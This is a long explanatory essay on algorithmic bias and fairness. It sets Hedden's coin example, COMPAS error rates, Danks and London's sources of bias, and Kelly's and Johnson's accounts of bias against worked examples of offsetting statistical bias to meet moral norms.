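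Green objects more broadly that all these measures assess only the moment of decision. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores treats like cases alike, which philosophers call *formal equality*. But if Black applicants went to worse schools, using the same standards for everyone will preserve the inequality. Green prefers *substantive equality*, whose goal is to remove the social hierarchies that produce such differences.

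### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), denies that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. In his example, each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

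In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. Predictions are still more accurate in room A, but only because its coins are easier to predict. The false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the PPVs are 75 and 60 percent.

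Hedden argues that this algorithm is perfectly fair to the people in room B, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, it satisfies only calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that violating the other ten may be evidence of unfairness but does not amount to unfairness.

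Calibration has problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that calibration can't ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 25 young men, 25 older men, 25 young women and 25 older women all have a score of 0.5. If 20 of the young men and 20 of the older women reoffend, but only 5 of the older men and 5 of the young women do, the score is calibrated by sex and by age. But it means an 80 percent risk for a young man and a 20 percent risk for a young woman. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group. COMPAS had a simpler version of this problem, since its scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of the women COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men.

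Other critics question how much a case about coins can show. Hedden concedes that the rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how the coins land, but replies that a single fair algorithm is enough to prove that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That is correct if the criterion is meant to apply to every possible algorithm. A reply to Hedden, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the criteria might still be necessary for fairness in some of today's most widely used decision-making systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone defend a norm of this restricted kind. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on everyone else. The people in room B are not a disadvantaged group, so Hedden's case is not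 a counterexample to this norm.

Babic and Johnson King, also discussed in the Encyclopedia, think fairness requires caring equally about each group. They look for evidence of equal concern in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532 Black reoffenders, a ratio of about three to two. For white defendants the numbers were 349 and 461, or about three to four. It looks as if someone had worried more about releasing dangerous people than about jailing harmless ones when the defendants were Black, and the reverse when they were white.

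Hellman had earlier proposed a similar test but regards a difference in the ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In Hedden's example, the ratio differs between the rooms even though their base rates are equal. The algorithm applies the same rule to everyone but makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B. All these philosophers could accept that the COMPAS figures need explaining, but they disagree about whether fairness strictly requires any statistical measure.

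### Who may demand a correction?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects to using egalitarian principles to call algorithms biased. It argues that in a policy debate, calling an algorithm biased is a demand that somebody fix it, limit its use or compensate its victims. On this view, pressing that demand on people who could reasonably reject it is authoritarian, much like demanding that they keep the Sabbath. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly from equally good evidence and have adequate moral motives. The objection applies to laws, official guidelines and activism, but not to a philosophy class or a company's decisions about its own product.

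The paper's main example is an algorithm that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Trained human graders catch 90 percent of the serious cases. The algorithm catches 97 percent among members of one ethnic group and 100 percent among everyone else. A strict egalitarian objects to the new inequality. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough will probably see nothing wrong, because 97 percent is well above the existing standard of care. Since both positions are reasonable, critics cannot legitimately call the algorithm biased as a way of publicly demanding a correction. If the algorithm caught only 89 percent of cases in the first group, the care would fall below the accepted standard, and using it on that group would be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice. Critics could then legitimately call it biased.

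The paper also disputes the assumption that adding to an existing injustice is always wrong. Taylor Swift's ticket sales may widen inequalities that favour white and conventionally attractive performers, but it isn't wrong for her to sell them. In another version of the screening example, members of the ethnic group make up at least 20 percent of diabetics but only 7.3 percent of referrals to specialists, partly because many have insecure jobs and can't afford time off for screening. The algorithm would find more of their cases than before, but their share of referrals would fall to 7.1 percent because it would help other patients more. One can reasonably hold that the hospital isn't responsible for correcting the job market. An algorithm should therefore count as biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust under even the most permissive reasonable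 theory of justice, and its users are undeniably shirking their responsibilities.

Libertarians accept almost any distribution that arises without force or fraud, so this definition might seem to excuse nearly everything. The paper argues that it would be unreasonable for libertarians to see nothing wrong with open racial discrimination, since they would have to deny that its victims suffer any wrongful harm or disrespect. Libertarians who think such discrimination is wrong but should not be illegal can still support social pressure against it. Some present inequalities in the United States also stem from slavery and illegal violence, which libertarians condemn.

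These answers leave two difficulties. If a society has kept one group poor, an algorithm that predicts repayment no less accurately for that group than for others can't be biased under the definition. Hellman's objection to such cases is therefore never considered, even though it is specifically about accurate predictions. The rule that the most permissive reasonable theory prevails also favours existing arrangements. An applicant who can't get a loan because of earlier discrimination might reasonably reject those arrangements too, but the rule requires only the algorithm's critics to justify their position.

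The objection does not apply to a critic who reports the facts and names a norm without demanding that others adopt it. Anyone can point out that the screening algorithm misses 3 percent of serious cases in one ethnic group and none in the others, and add that an egalitarian would think this unjust.

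## How do the published classifications of bias differ, and is one concept behind them?

Some published classifications sort biases by the standard an algorithm departs from, others by where the departure arises, and several mix the two. An egalitarian who calls the eye-screening algorithm unjust has named the standard, but the engineers who have to fix it also need to know the origin. They may have trained it on too few images from that ethnic group, or the clinic may have different cameras.

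### Five sources

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, by Danks and London, lists five places where bias can enter. The paper is about machines that act without a person checking each decision, which is why many of its examples involve vehicles and weapons.

One source of bias is *training data*. Suppose a company plans to sell a self-driving car throughout the United States but collects all its data in Pittsburgh. The car may learn the habits of Pittsburgh drivers and treat them as national. It would then have a statistical bias relative to the country's traffic, though perhaps none relative to Pittsburgh's. Training data can produce moral and legal biases too. Accurate records of unjust health care can lead a model to recommend similarly unjust care, and a hiring model trained on a firm's past decisions will probably keep rejecting older applicants if the firm illegally rejected them.

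*Algorithmic focus* concerns which of the available facts a model uses. If the law forbids lenders from considering an applicant's sex, a model that uses it has a legal bias even if all its estimates are right. But leaving out an informative fact can make estimates wrong. In the bank's records, 92 percent of owners and 84 percent of renters repaid. If the bank could not consider whether applicants rent, and knew nothing else about them, it would have to use the overall repayment rate of 87 percent as its estimate for everyone. That is five points too low for owners and three points too high for renters.

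Danks and London also describe a case where even the moral standard is unclear. Suppose gender correlates with a trait that affects job performance. Nobody would object to an employer using this trait, but it can't be measured. Using gender to predict performance would normally count as a moral bias, but here the employer would use it only as a proxy for the trait. Danks and London don't say whether that makes using gender permissible.

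*Algorithmic processing* covers what the algorithm does with its data. It includes deliberately biased estimators, such as the James-Stein estimator, and "ethical governors", modules that check a system's planned actions against moral rules and can block them. An autonomous weapon might have a governor that stops it from firing at enemy fighters near a UNESCO-protected site. Danks and London call the weapon statistically biased because it acts differently from how a neutral algorithm might. That stretches the term, since the weapon may identify its targets correctly but hold its fire.

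They think most processing biases are deliberate and many are beneficial. Some could still be harmful. A penalty that pulls all estimates towards a common value can lead a bank to underestimate how reliably a small group repays its loans, which the group's members might fairly resent. If the bank compensated by adding points to the scores of one sex, it could break a law against treating the sexes differently.

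A *transfer context* bias arises when someone uses an algorithm outside the setting it was meant for. A self-driving car built for American roads would drive on the wrong side in Britain, which is illegal and dangerous. A less obvious case is a rural clinic that adopts a system developed at a research hospital. The clinic's patients differ from the hospital's, so the system's estimates will almost certainly be off. If the system was also designed around the hospital's resources, it may allocate care badly at the clinic, which Danks and London count as a moral bias.

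Whether a bias counts as a transfer-context bias or a training-data bias depends on what the developer intended. If the company had meant its car for the whole world, the failure in Britain would count as a training-data bias, even though the car and the accident would be the same.

Finally, *interpretation* bias arises when a person or another program misreads an algorithm's output. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a number called "surveillance value". The number might be the probability that the person is doing something worth watching, their resemblance to past offenders, or the system's uncertainty about who they are. If it measures uncertainty but the software that directs the cameras treats it as a probability of wrongdoing, the software will overestimate the danger from people the system doesn't recognise, and it will watch people who have given no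 cause for suspicion. The police may also break the law if they search people on that basis.

Each of the five sources can therefore lead to a departure from a statistical, moral or legal standard. A developer can't tell what to fix from "biased data", which identifies only a source, or from "unfair to renters", which identifies only a standard. Danks and London accept that the five sources overlap and claim only that the list covers the vast majority of cases.

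### Other ways to divide the subject

Friedman and Nissenbaum had earlier divided unfair biases into three types. *Preexisting* bias comes from society or from the designers, *technical* bias comes from the technology, and *emergent* bias appears once people use the system. Stinson finds these types too coarse for Street Bump, the pothole app that worked best in wealthy neighbourhoods. Its bias could be any of the three, because smartphones were unequally distributed before the app existed, the app depends on technology found only in certain phones, and its designers misjudged who would be able to use it. Street Bump is easier to place on Danks and London's list, since the reports are unrepresentative data.

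Stinson prefers to ask separately where in a system a bias is located and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Facial recognition is much less accurate for Black women than for white men, and Stinson traces this to data sets with too few Black and female faces. Knowing that the bias is in the data doesn't help us much in judging whether the people who gathered the pictures were careless. Stinson attributes the shortage partly to the lack of diversity in computer science departments, which no single researcher created.

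Fazelpour and Danks classify biases by the stages of building and using a model, starting before there are any data. A university that wants to predict "student success" must first decide what success is. It might choose first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, using these predictions for admissions or financial aid may disadvantage them more than using predictions of second-year grades would. But they may benefit if the university uses the same predictions to decide whom to support. This later scheme fills a gap, because the choice of what to predict has no obvious place among the five sources.

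Mitchell and colleagues classify only faults in data, which they divide into statistical bias (poor samples and measurement errors) and societal bias. In Danks and London's terms, both have the same source, training data, but depart from different standards. Societal bias still differs from moral bias, because it is a fault in the world that is reflected in the data, whereas moral bias is a fault in a judgment, decision or system. A programmer who wrote a rule against hiring women, for example, would create a moral bias without using any data.

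The two faults in data can also share a cause. Mitchell and colleagues point out that racist policing makes arrests a distorted measure of crime, so the same injustice leads to a statistical bias. Their definition of societal bias refers to social structures that would run counter to the decision-maker's goals if they became part of a policy. Taken literally, this means that the data of a lender who was content with racial inequality could not contain any societal bias, which is surely not what they mean.

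Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, divide bias into inductive, sample and systemic. Inductive bias is a property of the learning algorithm, sample bias is a property of the data, and systemic bias is a property of society that the data reflect. They say that, strictly speaking, sample bias is not an algorithmic bias.

They also warn that correcting a sample can introduce new distortions. Suppose a data set has too few low-income households, and the developer adds more from one convenient region. The totals now look right, but the model will learn about poor households in that region and may fail elsewhere. Systemic bias is even harder to correct, because nobody has records of a society without it. Bridewell and colleagues argue that the most accurate model therefore risks prolonging the injustice. The fairest model, in their view, may make more errors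 because its developers must partly guess what fairer data would look like.

### Three standards for one term

Even authors who use the term "statistical bias" measure it against different standards. Danks and London give the true population value as their example of a statistical standard. Mitchell and colleagues compare the training sample with the world as it currently is. Fazelpour and Danks write that predictions of student success could be statistically biased if they "differ from previously observed training data".

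These standards agree if the records are accurate and representative and nothing changes between training and use. Otherwise the same model can be biased under one standard and unbiased under another. The bank's past borrowers repaid 87 percent of the time, but only 80 percent of its current applicants would repay. Suppose the bank discovers this by lending to a random sample of applicants, and adjusts its model so that the average prediction is 80 percent. Then a large local employer closes, and only 75 percent of next year's applicants would repay.

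The adjusted model's average prediction is seven points below the rate in its original training data, equal to the true rate in the world when the bank made the adjustment, and five points above the true rate among the people whose applications it will score.

The bank can compare a model with its training data without waiting for loans to come due. But almost any model that fits its records well will pass this test, however unrepresentative the records are. Under this test, the bank's correction from 87 to 80 percent also counts as a new bias. (Fazelpour and Danks offer the test as an illustration, not a full definition, and they discuss unrepresentative data at length elsewhere in the paper.) Comparing the model with the present world avoids the problem of unrepresentative records, but a model always makes predictions about people who come later. The true value in the target population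 is therefore the best default standard, although the bank can only estimate it beforehand.

The weapon that holds its fire does not depart from any of these three standards. Danks and London use a fourth, comparing the weapon's behavior with what a neutral algorithm would have done. This standard is hard to apply without agreeing on which algorithm is neutral.

### Four combinations

With the true value in the target population as the statistical standard, all four combinations of statistical and moral bias are possible:

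| | Morally biased | Not morally biased |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically biased | A model trained on arrests rates people in a heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as likely to offend as people elsewhere who offend just as often. | A health-care model learns from data that show the population as it ought to be, so that its decisions don't preserve unjust conditions. |
| Not statistically biased | A university's model correctly predicts that minority students will do worse because of racism there, and the university rejects them for that reason. | The self-driving car trained in Pittsburgh is used only in Pittsburgh. |

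The university example is adapted from Fazelpour and Danks, who stress that low predictions there reflect the racist system and nothing intrinsic to the students. The moral norm here might be that an institution shouldn't turn people away because of harm it would do to them. If the university used the same accurate predictions to find and remove the obstacles, the case would move to the right-hand column. The health-care model belongs in that column only if its developers are right about what the population ought to look like.

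Measurement can in principle determine which row a case belongs in, but the column depends on the moral norm applied. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that must distribute risk in an unavoidable crash. If all lives count equally, a car that puts its passengers first is morally biased, but people who think a car may give its passengers special weight would see no bias in that behaviour.

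Danks and London then suppose that people would trust self-driving cars only if the cars favoured their passengers. Since such cars should reduce road deaths overall, there might be a moral obligation to build them that way. Someone who thinks all lives count equally could regard this favouritism as a moral bias and still support it. The table does not distinguish moral biases that are wrong all things considered from those that are worth accepting.

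### Is there one concept?

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a *norm-theoretic account*, on which a bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. This resembles Danks and London's definition, but Kelly distinguishes a non-pejorative sense of the word from a pejorative one. A coin is biased in the non-pejorative sense if it departs from the standard of a fair coin. In the pejorative sense, a biased referee is one who departs from a *genuine* norm, meaning one that people ought to follow, such as impartiality between teams.

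If one estate agent in a segregated town sells houses to Black families when every other agent refuses, that agent systematically departs from local convention. Under Danks and London's definition, this is a bias relative to the convention. It is not a bias in Kelly's pejorative sense, because the convention is not a genuine norm that anyone ought to have followed.

Which norm applies can also depend on a person's role. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a woman at a swimming pool who deliberates impartially even though she has a special obligation to one of the children in danger. Most people would find her callous, but would not think this of a lifeguard whose job is to protect everyone equally.

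Kelly can therefore treat the statistician's bias and the moralist's bias as departures of the same general kind, one non-pejorative and the other pejorative. The account also helps explain why accusations of bias so often lead to counter-accusations. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, notes that on Kelly's view people judge by norms they take to be genuine. When they examine themselves, they usually find that they comply with their own norms, and conclude that only their opponents are biased. The COMPAS dispute fits this pattern fairly well, since each side judged the tool by its own measure of fairness.

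The account has trouble with systematic mistakes that nobody would call biases. Johnson's example is someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". Kelly considers similar cases, including systematic errors in long division, and replies that the account is an *explication*, which makes an everyday concept more precise for theoretical use and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

Kelly also thinks that typical biases violate, or seem to violate, a norm of *symmetry*, which requires us to treat like cases alike. Mispronouncing a name doesn't favour anyone over anyone else. A model that overstates every applicant's risk by five points doesn't either, but statisticians call it biased. Kelly could answer that the model is asymmetric because its errors all go in one direction, but symmetry would then have much less to do with how anyone treats people.

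Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson start from a different problem, which is how people can learn from limited evidence. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, defines a bias as a bent or tendency, which is not wrong in itself. Stage magicians use biased coins to delight an audience, but it is wrong to bet with one against people who think it is fair. Antony argues that people couldn't learn anything without biases, because any finite amount of evidence is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. Young children, for example, hear far too little speech to work out the grammar of a language from the evidence alone, and Antony follows the linguist Noam Chomsky in thinking that innate assumptions make up for the missing evidence.

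In the *functional account* that Johnson develops from this idea, a bias is whatever fills such a gap by systematically favouring some conclusions over others that fit the evidence equally well. One of Johnson's examples is a flat picture of two shaded circles. Most people see one circle as a bump and the other as a hollow, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption is usually right for humans, because sunlight comes from above. A deep-sea creature that usually saw things lit from below would need the opposite assumption, and would see the bump as a hollow. The closest forerunner of Johnson's account is Tom Mitchell's work on inductive bias.

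Johnson uses the case of Mary, who applies for graduate study in mathematics, to show how the account groups very different biases. One evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary "seems" unsuitable. The third is a program trained on data about past students, and most of the successful ones were men. All three conclude that Mary is unsuitable because she is a woman, so they have the same bias in the functional sense, although only the first holds a sexist belief that an interviewer could discover by asking.

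A fourth evaluator looks only at test scores and deliberately avoids learning the applicant's sex. Johnson thinks this method may also be biased, if unequal access to test preparation explains both why women score lower and why the method tends to exclude them. Describing biases by what they do can therefore reveal resemblances that we would miss if we looked only for prejudiced beliefs. The remedies may still differ, since arguing with the person who wrote the books would not change the program.

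Because the functional account treats bias as neutral, it needs a separate explanation of bad biases. Antony argues that the same mental habits can produce good biases in one environment and bad ones in another. Generalising from a few examples helps children learn about animals, but it can produce prejudice in a society shaped by injustice. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can give harmless results from one set of records and unjust results from another. Antony makes an exception for wanting a particular conclusion to be true, which distorts inquiry in a way that useful assumptions don't. For that reason, Antony thinks tobacco companies shouldn't fund research into the health effects of smoking.

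*In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly's reply to critics, argues against Johnson that many typical biases don't involve underdetermination. A judge who has conclusive evidence against a friend and acquits anyway seems to be an example, since the evidence settles the question. Some statistical biases don't involve underdetermination either. A bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too high is biased, but its error doesn't come from a choice between hypotheses. Conversely, an inductive bias need not produce a statistical one.

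Johnson's account covers prejudice and inductive bias but fits the statistician's usage poorly. Kelly's covers statistical and moral bias but has more difficulty with assumptions that usually lead to the truth, such as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. Kelly tries to include these as violations of symmetry, the supposed rule of treating like cases alike, because the visual system favours one of several interpretations that fit the evidence equally well. But Kelly doesn't think that rule is always a genuine norm, since a donkey between two identical bales of hay has to treat them differently or starve.

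Johnson sees the donkey's problem as another case of underdetermination, and suggests that the two accounts overlap here, since both find biases where staying neutral isn't workable. The overlap is real, but it doesn't help explain the judge or the bathroom scale. Johnson concedes that the search for a unified theory may not show that all biases belong to one natural kind. On present evidence they probably don't, and "systematic departure from a standard" is more a useful description of both statistical and moral bias than a discovery about their nature.

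### Can a bias be good?

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly uses that sense to defend the norm-theoretic account against counterexamples and to answer sceptics who say that we can't know there is an external world. Kelly concedes that we are biased against the sceptics' hypotheses but maintains that we know them to be false. Berker argues that the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses fails in both cases. In reply, Kelly defends the possibility of such "biased knowing" and denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

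If Berker is right about English, "a good bias" is close to a contradiction, and designers who add a bias on purpose would do better to call it an adjustment and state its size and direction. Their mathematics would not change, because statisticians define bias by a formula, regardless of what the everyday word implies. Danks and London's classification could also be kept under another name, but they would be wrong to present their neutral usage as an older sense of the ordinary word.

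Antony and Johnson think good biases are common. The assumption that light comes from above is one, and so is any inductive bias that suits the problem a program has to solve. But a bias that is useful for learning isn't necessarily fair.

According to Kelly, whether a bias can be good depends on the sense of "bias". A bias in the non-pejorative sense can be good without any paradox, as with a magician's biased coin. A bias in the pejorative sense always breaks a genuine norm, but another norm may sometimes require it. For example, if kidnappers will kill a hostage unless a referee fixes a game, morality might require the referee to make decisions that are biased in the pejorative sense.

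If accuracy is only a standard people happen to measure the health-care model by, the model is like the coin, and its developers break no genuine norm by departing from accuracy. But if doctors and patients are entitled to accurate estimates, the model is like the referee. Its developers then break one norm to satisfy another, and they owe the doctors and patients a justification.

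## Why can a statistical bias offset a moral one?

Developers who must justify a model to doctors and patients have to explain how it can be morally better for being factually inaccurate. They can start from the point that something is biased only relative to a standard. Kelly gives the example of a woman who is certain before a trial that the defendant is guilty, because she saw him commit the crime. She would be biased as a judge or juror, and her certainty would be grounds for an appeal. But she is unbiased as a witness, and her testimony would be less credible if she were unsure. Kelly makes the same point about a poll on the American president's popularity that covers only Louisiana. The poll is a textbook case of bias if it is meant to measure national opinion, but it may measure opinion in Louisiana very well.

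Statistical standards concern how people are, while moral norms concern how others ought to treat them. If an injustice has shaped the facts, a model that matches them may lead to treatment that breaches a moral norm, so satisfying the norm may require a model that departs from the facts. Developers in that position can accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one without contradiction, just as a court can let the woman testify but keep her off the jury.

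The argument shows only that a statistical bias can offset a moral one. A particular statistical bias may still be too large, in the wrong direction or unnecessary. For example, if the norm concerns who gets a loan rather than what score they receive, a bank might be able to satisfy it without changing any estimates.

### Biased parts and unbiased wholes

Using one bias to offset another makes sense only if we judge the system as a whole. Public Discourse quotes Kelly's remark that "a whole might be unbiased even if its constituent parts are biased", and illustrates it with the courts, where each lawyer argues for only one side but a contest between them under agreed rules is more likely to produce a fair verdict. Kelly also argues that a news organisation could report each event without bias and still be biased overall, presumably because of which events it chooses to cover.

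The court example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. If two opposite biases differ greatly in size, most of the larger one remains.

Kelly also argues that a biased process can have an unbiased outcome. In the review's example, a pollster interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city, which happens to be perfectly representative of the United States. The result is right, but the pollster has no reason to trust it and couldn't expect to repeat it elsewhere. A developer who offsets a known bias also gets good results from a faulty process, but does so on purpose. Those results still depend on circumstances staying the same. Kelly notes that a severely biased person can be highly reliable if the bias happens to fit the environment, and that person would presumably become unreliable if the environment changed.

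The whole system usually includes the people who act on an algorithm's output. Fazelpour and Danks point out that harm can result when either the algorithm or the person it advises is biased, even if the other is not. People can also offset an algorithm's bias. Danks and London suggest that if an algorithm relies on information it shouldn't use, and nobody can remove that information, its user could compensate by refusing to act on the output alone.

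### Cancelling an error

Danks and London describe two ways of using one bias against another. A developer may add a statistical bias to cancel another statistical bias, which makes the system's results correct, or to satisfy a moral norm, which makes the results less accurate.

According to Kelly, the word "bias" entered English in the 1500s as a term in bowls, a game played with balls that are heavier on one side and therefore curve. Players who know the curve routinely offset it by aiming to one side of the target.

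Danks and London consider data with a bias that nobody can remove at the source. Suppose a clinic scores its patients' need for care from 0 to 100, and true need averages 50 in both group A and group B. People in group B see doctors less often, so their records miss some illnesses and their recorded need averages only 40. The developer adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group B. This upward bias cancels the downward bias in the records, so the system's average for group B is 50, which is correct.

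If the clinic's norm is to treat people according to their need, using the uncorrected scores would breach it by moving members of group B down the waiting list. Correcting the statistical bias also corrects the moral one, so the developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

The correction guarantees only that the group's average is right. Suppose everyone in group B has a true need of 50, but the records are accurate for half of them and show 30 for the other half. Adding 10 points gives scores of 60 and 40, so every score is now wrong by 10. The average squared error still falls from 200 to 100, but people whose records were accurate now score higher than equally ill people in group A. The clinic could do better by finding out whose records are incomplete.

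### Departing from the facts to satisfy a norm

Suppose that a bank has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. In group A 80 percent would repay, compared with 60 percent in group B, and the gap stems from past exclusion. The bank adopts the norm that applicants shouldn't be worse off because of that exclusion, so it scores everyone at 70 percent. If it lends to people who score at least 65, both groups get loans. If it had scored applicants at their own group's accurate average, group B would have gotten none.

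The bank's score is 10 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B, but its average across all applicants is exactly right, much as the Louisiana poll is right for Louisiana but wrong for the country. The two errors cancel only in that overall average, so each group's average is still wrong. In the clinic, the two errors cancelled within each patient group, which made each group's average correct.

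The total also depends on the mix of groups. If 90 percent of applicants belonged to group A, the overall repayment rate would be 78 percent. Scoring everyone at 78 would be 2 points too low for group A and 18 points too high for group B, so a small group's estimates would move much further than a large group's. An average that is correct for applicants may also be wrong for borrowers. If the bank scores everyone at 70 percent and makes 100 loans to group A and 300 to group B, it will expect 280 borrowers to repay, but only 260 will.

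A bank can get the same scores by withholding information. If the bank knows only each applicant's group and deletes that fact, its best estimate for everyone is 70 percent. Danks and London describe deliberately not using informative facts as a source of statistical bias that can free an algorithm of moral bias. In practice, proxies such as addresses would probably restore some of the gap between the groups.

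Scores can be biased even when they are equal. In Kelly's example of a biased judgment of equality, a parent concludes that their child performed as well as the best student at a recital, when the best student was clearly better. Similarly, someone who saw only that the bank gave both groups 70 percent couldn't tell whether it was reporting the facts or adjusting them.

Danks and London's health-care model is trained on data that show the population as it ought to be, and its decisions will influence the future population, which may not be true in the loan example. Suppose people in one district rarely visit a doctor because there is no clinic nearby. A model trained on accurate records will predict few visits, and a health service that follows it will not build a clinic. A model trained on the desired distribution will predict more visits, and if the service builds a clinic, more people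 will come, so a prediction that was wrong at first may later be right.

Few estimates can come true in this way. Overstating how often people in the district go to the doctor might lead to a clinic opening there, which they then use, but overstating how well a drug works on them won't make it work better. The developers therefore need to know which facts depend on the system's decisions before they replace real data with data that describe a more desirable situation.

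### Getting the direction and size right

Kelly describes two bad archers. One misses in every direction, while the other has a faulty technique and always misses low and to the left. Only the second can improve by aiming high and to the right. Similarly, developers can offset a bias only if they know its direction and rough size.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that worked in the wrong direction. McConvey and colleagues tested six fairness corrections on a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes, using records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic ones. One correction was supposed to favour the disadvantaged group in uncertain cases, but it treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. That group was international students,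 so the correction raised their figure to 92.1 percent and lowered the domestic one to 71.3 percent, widening the gap from 16 points to almost 21. When McConvey and colleagues identified the disadvantaged group from the gap in predictions, the same method narrowed the gap.

A second correction, also intended to favour international students, shows that developers can misjudge what will help a group. Advisers would contact only students predicted to fail. Among international students who were struggling, the correction raised the share wrongly predicted to succeed from 56 to 77 percent, so more of them would have missed out on help.

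It is easy to get the size of a correction wrong even when its direction is clear. If the clinic adds 20 points to group B's scores instead of 10, the group's average rises to 60. The scores are then as wrong as they were before the correction, but group A now loses out.

The clinic also has to estimate the size of the shortfall, and the estimate may be poor. Suppose it examines a few people in group B, and its estimate of the shortfall is right on average but has a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the full estimate gives the group's average score an expected squared error of 20², or 400. Adding nothing gives an error of only 10², or 100. The best policy is to add a fifth of the estimate:

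(0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 20)² = 80

Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, study this problem for models that predict how much an intervention, such as a marketing offer, will change people's behaviour. They estimate a model's bias for each group by comparing its predictions with a randomised experiment. Subtracting the whole estimated bias works on average, but it tends to overcorrect small or noisy groups and can leave the groups further apart. They therefore subtract only part of the estimate, and less of it when the estimate is noisy. This applies shrinkage to the correction instead of the prediction. Small minorities will often get the weakest corrections because they have the fewest records.

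People overcorrect too. Kelly writes that trying not to be biased is a common way of ending up biased, and *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) reports what looks like an example. Referees in the American women's basketball league had shown little racial bias. But after the press widely covered such bias among referees in the men's league, the NBA, players in the women's league began to receive significantly fewer foul calls when more of the referees were of the opposite race. The effect disappeared in the long term.

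### Correcting the same bias twice

Two adjustments that would each be correct alone can also overcorrect when combined. Suppose the team that prepares the clinic's data notices the shortfall in group B and adds 10 points. The team that builds the model has read the same report about the records and adds another 10. Group B's average is now 60, which is 10 points too high. The average will also be too high if doctors start keeping better records and nobody removes the old correction.

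Danks and London observe that compensating biases can enter a system at many points, from the data to the person who reads the output. This is an opportunity, as they say, but it also makes double correction more likely. The teams therefore have to share a record of what each has changed, and someone has to check the final scores against actual need.

Direct evidence of double correction is scarce. The closest is from *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022), which applied up to three fairness corrections in a row, to the data, the training and the finished predictions. It tested 50 combinations on four standard data sets. Two corrections usually gave fairer results than one, but a single correction did better in 44 percent of comparisons. Adding a third was as likely to reduce fairness as to improve it, and it reduced predictive performance in 75 percent of comparisons.

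On average, the corrections did not reverse the gap between groups. The advantaged group received favourable predictions 12 percentage points more often than the other group without any correction, and 5 points more often with two corrections. But Ghai and colleagues mostly compared the size of gaps regardless of direction, so a combination that turned a 3-point advantage for one group into a 3-point advantage for the other would seem to have changed nothing.

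### Agreeing on the norm and the cost

The clinic can check its correction against patients' true need, but no fact about repayment makes 70 percent the right score for the bank to use. That score only keeps the overall average correct. If past exclusion explains the whole gap, group B would presumably have repaid at 80 percent without it, like group A. A bank that wanted to score people as if the exclusion had never happened would then give both groups 80. Compared with actual repayment, that score would be right for group A, 20 points too high for group B and 10 points too high overall. If exclusion explains only half of the gap, group B would get 70 and group A would stay at 80.

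Developers therefore need to agree on a norm and to know what caused the gap. Fazelpour and Danks doubt that agreement will come easily. Members of a university, for example, may disagree about how much weight to give to keeping students enrolled, remedying past inequities and spending money efficiently. People with different values can often support the same policy in politics, but Fazelpour and Danks argue that in machine learning even small differences in values almost always lead to different algorithms, because developers must give each aim an exact weight.

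The remaining condition is that the statistical bias must do little harm. Danks and London defend such a bias assuming it is "relatively innocuous or minor". A 10-point error may be minor for a large bank, but it matters to a borrower who can't repay and ends up in debt. One method McConvey and colleagues tested caused much larger problems. It set separate cut-offs so that the model would predict success for about half of each group. This reduced the gap between domestic and international students to about 3 points, but it flagged roughly half of all students as at risk, when advisers could reach at most about a quarter. It also wrongly flagged 50 percent of the international students who went on to succeed, up from 2 percent.

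Who is harmed depends partly on scarcity. Kelly imagines a college with unlimited places that admits one small group by a lower standard. This doesn't reduce any other applicant's chances, and when Kelly describes the case, people disagree about whether the process is biased against everyone else. If places are limited, the bias seems much clearer. The clinic's extra points for group B wouldn't harm group A if the clinic could treat everybody, but most organisations use scores because they can't serve everyone.

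### When biases cannot offset each other

Two biases can cancel out only if they are of the same kind. The clinic's records and its adjustment both change a score for need, so a 10-point change from one can offset a 10-point change from the other. But if the law forbids lenders to use an applicant's sex, a lender that uses it can't make up for that by adjusting the scores afterwards, because using the information at all is illegal.

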